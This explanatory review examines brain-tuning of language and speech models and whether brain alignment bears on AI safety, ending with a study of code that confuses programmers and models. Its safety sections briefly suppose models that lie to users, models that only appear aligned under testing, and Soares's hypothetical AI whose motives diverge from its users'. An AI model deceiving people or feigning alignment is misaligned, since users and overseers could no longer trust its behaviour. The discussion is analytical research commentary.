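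This kind of training might damage a model regardless of the target. As a control, Merlin and Toneva trained "brain-preserving" models in the same way on the same text, but with the brain images in shuffled order. They compared a misaligned model with its brain-preserving counterpart only if the misaligned model had significantly lower brain alignment and the two did not differ significantly in word prediction. For BERT on *Harry Potter*, six of the eight participants met these conditions. Selecting participants this way makes sense for studying the effect of lost alignment, but the results describe only cases where the manipulation worked.

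They then ran more than 200 language tests, covering syntax, meaning, word forms, reasoning and discourse. In each test, they used a simple classifier to predict a linguistic property from the model's representations, such as whether the verb agrees with the subject in "the cucumber were hurled". The tests therefore measure what information is easy to extract from a model, which isn't quite the same as what the model can do with it.

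Merlin and Toneva summarised the results as a win rate. They ran each test with six random seeds, and a model won only if its scores were significantly higher than the other's. For each participant and test, they averaged the wins over the versions trained on different parts of the recordings to get a win score. For example, if there are four pairs of versions and the brain-preserving model wins three, with the last undecided, its win score is 0.75 and the misaligned model's is 0. The win rate is the average of these scores over tests and participants. It shows how often a model wins but not by how much, so a high win rate could come from many small differences.

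Across the six combinations of model and dataset, the brain-preserving models had a significantly higher win rate overall. They were also ahead in each of the five areas of language, but none of those averaged differences was significant. The clearest result was for BERT on *Harry Potter*, with significant differences in all five areas. The results were weakest for GPT-2, whose overall difference just missed significance on *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055) and whose results on the Moth stories were inconsistent. A weak effect on language would be expected on the Moth stories, because the training had significantly reduced GPT-2's brain alignment for only three of the six participants.

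Merlin and Toneva also trained brain-tuned versions without the reversal, and these beat the brain-preserving models in all six combinations. This comparison may overstate the benefit of brain-tuning, because the brain-preserving models had undergone reversed training on scrambled data, which may have harmed them. The brain-tuned models did better than the original pretrained models in most settings but worse in some.

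### Is brain alignment necessary for language ability?

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is "necessary to maintain linguistic competence", but their experiment supports a weaker claim. A representation predicts brain activity because it contains information that the brain also tracks, and much of that information is about language. Oota, Gupta and Toneva had already shown that BERT's brain alignment depends partly on six properties, including verb tense and the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree. The benchmark that Merlin and Toneva used includes all six. If the reversed training removes information about tree depth because it helps predict the recordings, a classifier trained to detect tree depth will do worse. The loss of grammatical information would then explain both the lower brain score and the lower test score, without resemblance to the brain having any effect of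 its own.

The shuffled control can't resolve this, because scrambled recordings have no consistent relationship to the text and so give the reversed training little systematic information to remove. The two models therefore differ in both their brain alignment and how much linguistic information they have lost. Similar word prediction on the stories doesn't guarantee that they retain the same grammatical information, since a model can often predict the next word without it.

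A better control would remove a comparable amount of linguistic information that doesn't help predict the brain. If the brain-misaligned model still did worse than the control, the case that brain alignment plays a special role would be much stronger. Researchers could also preserve the known grammatical properties during the reversed training and check whether performance dropped on other tests. For now, the experiment shows that it's hard to remove what predicts the brain without also removing information about language.

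### Limits of data and scale

Brain recordings are scarce compared with ordinary training data. Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT were trained on about 960 hours of audio and Whisper on 680,000, while the original brain-tuning study had 6.4 hours per listener. The Courtois NeuroMod project, which recorded the *Friends* viewers, is one of the largest sources. According to *A Multimodal Sequence-to-Sequence Model for Cross-Subject Prediction of Brain Responses* (2025), the data it released publicly for a prediction contest cover about 65 hours of video, with extensive recordings from four people. The same four people supplied all the brain data for *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026). Models tuned on so few brains may pick up quirks of those individuals, though the transfer to new listeners suggests they also learn something more general.

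More data should help, since the gains in the single-person and multi-person speech experiments grew with the amount of brain data. But simply pooling datasets may not be enough. When Moussa and Toneva added the Moth recordings to RABBiT's training data, its predictions didn't consistently improve. They suggest that combining different kinds of recordings needs more care. Combining them is also one of the tasks in the BrainAlign job advertisements.

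Moussa and colleagues found that brain-tuning brought the small version of HuBERT close to the large version, which has 320 million parameters, in both brain alignment and downstream performance. But with the amount of brain data fixed, larger models gained less on downstream tasks. This would be expected if larger models already capture most of the information that a few hours of brain recordings can provide. RABBiT also did not improve significantly with a larger speech model.

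None of these experiments shows a gain on a large current model. The largest model these researchers tuned was Llama-3.2-1B, with about 1 billion parameters, and the evidence for it consists of classifier tests on its representations. The comparisons with text models make a gain on a large model harder to predict, because a small speech model can learn about meaning from either Llama or brain recordings, but a large text model already has the information Llama could provide.

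These experiments also leave BrainAlign's main premise untested. The project started in 2025 from the view that language models are weak at long-range understanding, but the leading models have become far more capable since then, so the premise needs checking again. The brain-tuning studies can't test it because their models learned from very short inputs: 2 to 16 seconds of audio, 12 seconds of video, or the words shown during five brain images. A listener's brain activity may reflect something from half an hour earlier in the story, but a model that receives only the last 16 seconds can't connect the two. To test whether brain recordings improve long-range understanding, researchers would have to tune a current model on much longer passages and compare it with an untuned version on questions about whole books.

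## Brain alignment and AI safety

Even if brain-tuning gave a model a better understanding of whole books, its AI alignment could still be poor, because brain alignment measures what information a model computes and AI alignment depends on what the model does with that information. For example, a model with high brain alignment might predict a reader's brain activity during a crime novel very well, including activity that reflects who is lying to whom, and still lie to its own users.

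"Misaligned" and "model organism" also have different meanings in Toneva's research and in AI safety. In AI safety, a misaligned model pursues goals that nobody wants, and there is no reason to think that Merlin and Toneva's brain-misaligned models do this. Toneva uses "model organism" for a model that researchers study to learn about the brain, while safety researchers use it for a model they have deliberately given a bad trait, such as a tendency to deceive, so that they can study the trait and test remedies.

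### What Toneva has said about safety

Toneva mentions safety only briefly in her published work. When MPI-SWS announced BrainAlign, it mentioned that AI systems have difficulty with human intent. This bears on AI alignment because a system that misunderstands a request may do something nobody asked for. But a system can also understand a request and act against it, and better language understanding wouldn't prevent that. Merlin and Toneva mention that brain-aligned models may be safer and more trustworthy, but they attribute the idea to other researchers, and their own tests all measure language ability. Toneva doesn't discuss risks from AI in her 2026 essay.

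Toneva addresses the link between brain alignment and AI safety most directly in *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025), on which she is one of four senior authors. Representational alignment is the degree to which any two systems represent things in the same way, so brain alignment is one case of it. Sucholutsky and colleagues conclude that systems can behave similarly without representational alignment, and that having it does not guarantee similar behaviour. For example, two sorting programs can produce the same ordered list through entirely different steps. Two systems can also represent an input similarly at first, then diverge in later stages and respond differently.

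They still consider it a possible tool for AI alignment, partly because behavioural tests can't establish whether a model will stay aligned or only appears aligned under test conditions. They also see risks. People might find it harder to recognise text from a more human-like model as AI-generated, and someone has to decide which humans the model should resemble.

### The case for training on brain data

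The idea that Merlin and Toneva cite comes from *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024). They argue that people are a useful model for safe AI because they cope well with unfamiliar situations, work out what others mean, and can cooperate. Current AI models can fail badly in unfamiliar situations. In *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay for The Transmitter, one of the roadmap's authors describes an image model that recognised a photo of a chihuahua but confidently called it a microwave when noise too faint for people to notice was added.

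The roadmap covers seven routes. Some are very ambitious, such as simulating a brain in biophysical detail or giving a simulated brain a simulated body. Others would copy the robustness of the human senses, scale up models from cognitive science, infer what rewards the brain pursues, or use neuroscientists' methods to interpret AI systems. Toneva's group works on the remaining route, fine-tuning AI models on brain data, and Mineault and colleagues describe the group's first brain-tuning results as highly promising.

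Developers already train models on human behaviour, for instance by having people rate a model's answers. But a model can learn to imitate behaviour through a shortcut that fails in new situations. Mineault and colleagues hope that brain recordings could give a model information about how people reach a decision as well as what they decide. They expect this to be most useful where people can't easily supply a label or explain themselves, as with moral judgements or a driver's reaction to avoid an accident. Brain recordings might also help with states that behaviour can hide, such as malice or insincerity.

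Brain data is worth using only if it offers something that cheaper data can't. Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate that many kinds of human behaviour convey at most about 10 bits of information per second. The best fMRI result in their survey came close, at about 7, but behaviour is far cheaper to collect. They therefore see fMRI as suitable for proofs of concept, and look to implanted electrodes and ultrasound for larger datasets. Because brain recordings are noisy, they also want tens of hours of recordings per person, and ideally hundreds.

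The recordings would need different content, too. Mineault and colleagues recommend scanning people while they make moral and social decisions, for example in negotiation games such as Diplomacy. Toneva's group has mostly used stories and a sitcom, which contain plenty of moral situations but don't require the people in the scanner to decide anything.

### Do human-like representations help?

The evidence is better for vision models, though much of it comes from human judgements instead of brain recordings. In one experiment that Mineault and colleagues describe, researchers used people's judgements of similarity among sets of three images to train a teacher model, which then produced many more such judgements. Vision models tuned on these generalised better from a few examples and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images. In another experiment, people clicked on the important parts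 of an image, and models trained to rely on the same parts became more robust to small image changes designed to cause errors.

However, making a model more human-like doesn't always improve it. *Alignment between human and AI minds*, a summary from Sucholutsky's lab, describes a U-shaped relationship between how closely models' representations match people's and how well the models perform. This would mean that models at both ends do better than those in the middle, so a very un-human model could get worse as it became slightly more human-like.

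The argument about values is more speculative. According to the forum review *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?*, human values might be much easier to map onto an AI system's picture of the world if that picture overlaps strongly with ours. However, the review found only weak evidence that brains and current AI systems naturally arrive at common representations.

Sucholutsky and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zou and colleagues found directions related to honesty in models' representations, then shifted the representations to make the models behave more honestly. They take this as a hint that human-like representations could help with values. It is only a hint because Zou and colleagues used ordinary models, without first making their representations more human-like.

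### An attempt to improve moral judgement

A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people starting out in AI safety research, tried to improve a model's moral judgement with brain data. They used existing fMRI recordings of people who read short scenarios describing moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each on a four-point scale. Another group had already reduced these recordings to activity in 1,024 brain regions.

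The team trained four text models, including two versions of BERT, to predict this activity and to classify actions in ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. The team compared these models with the same models trained on ETHICS alone. Across about 450 training runs, adding the brain data did not consistently improve performance. The larger version of BERT gained 2.5 percent on the standard test set and 1 percent on a harder one, but both gains were within the range of error.

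The training had also failed to raise the models' brain scores significantly, so the experiment leaves open whether brain alignment improves moral judgement. A positive result would have needed a further control, since the participants' ratings might have helped as much as their scans. The team prepared their code for this comparison but didn't run it. Mineault and colleagues cite null results from tuning language models on fMRI data about moral decisions, and suggest that there may have been too little data.

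Mineault and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that they had not yet seen a clear demonstration of brain data improving a model in a way directly relevant to AI safety. The brain-tuning studies of 2025 and 2026 described in the previous section don't provide one, because none of them tested whether a brain-tuned model was more honest or less willing to help with something harmful.

### Understanding people and caring about them

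Even with more data, this approach might fail because the recordings don't contain the information needed for AI alignment. When someone follows a story, their brain activity reflects what is happening in the story and probably reveals little about what they want. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the researcher Steven Byrnes's theory that the brain has a learning subsystem, which models the world and makes plans, and a steering subsystem, which trains the first. Byrnes places the neocortex in the learning subsystem. Toneva's group trains mainly on recordings from the cortex, so if Byrnes is right, brain-tuning would teach a model how people understand the world but not what drives them.

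Human motives aren't always good. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that humans wage war and favour their own groups, and they recommend copying only selected abilities. Researchers can choose which brain regions to train on, as Policzer and colleagues did with a region involved in perceiving social interaction. But that region is presumably as useful for deceiving people as for helping them.

In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2023) makes a related argument about copying human thought. He imagines an AI trained to think like the mathematician John von Neumann. It might reproduce von Neumann's way of thinking perfectly, then use it to work out that it isn't human and that its motives may differ from those of the people using it. Soares thinks an AI will obviously be able to learn what people want, and that the hard part is getting it to care.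 Quintin Pope, who co-wrote the essay Soares was criticising, replied that a model can easily learn human values and connect them to its decisions. He therefore expects AI to become aligned before it becomes capable of destroying civilisation.

In the same thread, a commenter involved in the AI Safety Camp project tried to connect this dispute to brain scores. The argument had three steps:

- Models represent concepts that matter for AI alignment, including human values, much as people do.
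- Deceptive strategies are harder for the models to arrive at.
- Fine-tuning favours strategies that use concepts a model can already access easily.

If all three hold, training should tend to produce a model that acts on human values. Another commenter objected that the cited brain studies show only that one can "sort of model brain activations". This commenter would have been more interested in a fit good enough to reconstruct brain activity from a model, or the reverse, without losing any function. The first commenter agreed that the papers weren't very relevant to AI alignment and had meant them mostly as examples of method.

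The sceptic was right about the evidence. Finn found that a few percent of a representation's dimensions can account for its entire brain score, so the remaining dimensions could encode goals that the score doesn't reflect. But researchers could test the third step of the argument by brain-tuning a model, giving it and an untuned copy the same safety training, and comparing how the two behave in situations that the training didn't cover.

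### Where programmers and models get confused

A more modest use of brain recordings may be to make AI-assisted programming more reliable. In *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025) compared programmers' brain responses to code with a language model's uncertainty about the same code. Toneva and Sven Apel, a professor of software engineering at Saarland University, advised the lead author.

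The researchers used existing recordings of 24 programmers, who each worked out the results of 72 short pieces of Java code. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG), while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Some of the code contained an "atom of confusion", a short, valid pattern that tends to mislead people. For example, `int R = 3 + V1++;` adds 3 to V1 and only then increases V1 by one. The clean version does this in two statements. Confusing code produces a stronger signal at the front of the head, which peaks about 600 milliseconds after the programmer looks at the code. Readers show a similar response when a sentence ends in an unexpected but plausible way.

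For the model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, they measured perplexity. For a single token, which is a word, symbol or fragment of code, this is

perplexity = 1 / p

where p is the probability that the model gave to that token. If the model gave it a 1 percent chance, its perplexity is 100. In confusing code, higher peaks of perplexity went with stronger brain responses, with a rank correlation of 0.47. In the clean versions the correlation was only 0.05, which was not significant. Several smaller models gave very similar results.

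Abdelsalam and colleagues then used the peaks to search for confusing code automatically. They found 46 of the 72 known confusing patterns (64 percent) and 154 regions that nobody had labelled. In *When AI and Humans Stumble Over Program Code* (2025), MPI-SWS announced that the new regions also coincided with increased brain activity. The paper's results are weaker, because the correlation between perplexity and brain response wasn't significant for the new regions alone. The method therefore looks more useful as a supplement to existing lists of confusing patterns than as a replacement.

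In the same announcement, Toneva called the study a step towards understanding "the alignment between humans and machines". Here "alignment" means that people and models have trouble with the same code, a different sense of the word from brain alignment or AI alignment.

A programming tool could use these results to flag code that people are likely to misread, which would help them review code written by AI. But if people and models have trouble in the same places, a human reviewer may be least reliable where the model was least certain. The study doesn't establish how often this would cause errors, because a model can assign `V1++` a low probability and still work out the right answer. The match may also be weaker for today's much stronger coding models, since Abdelsalam and colleagues note that language models become less like human readers beyond a certain size.
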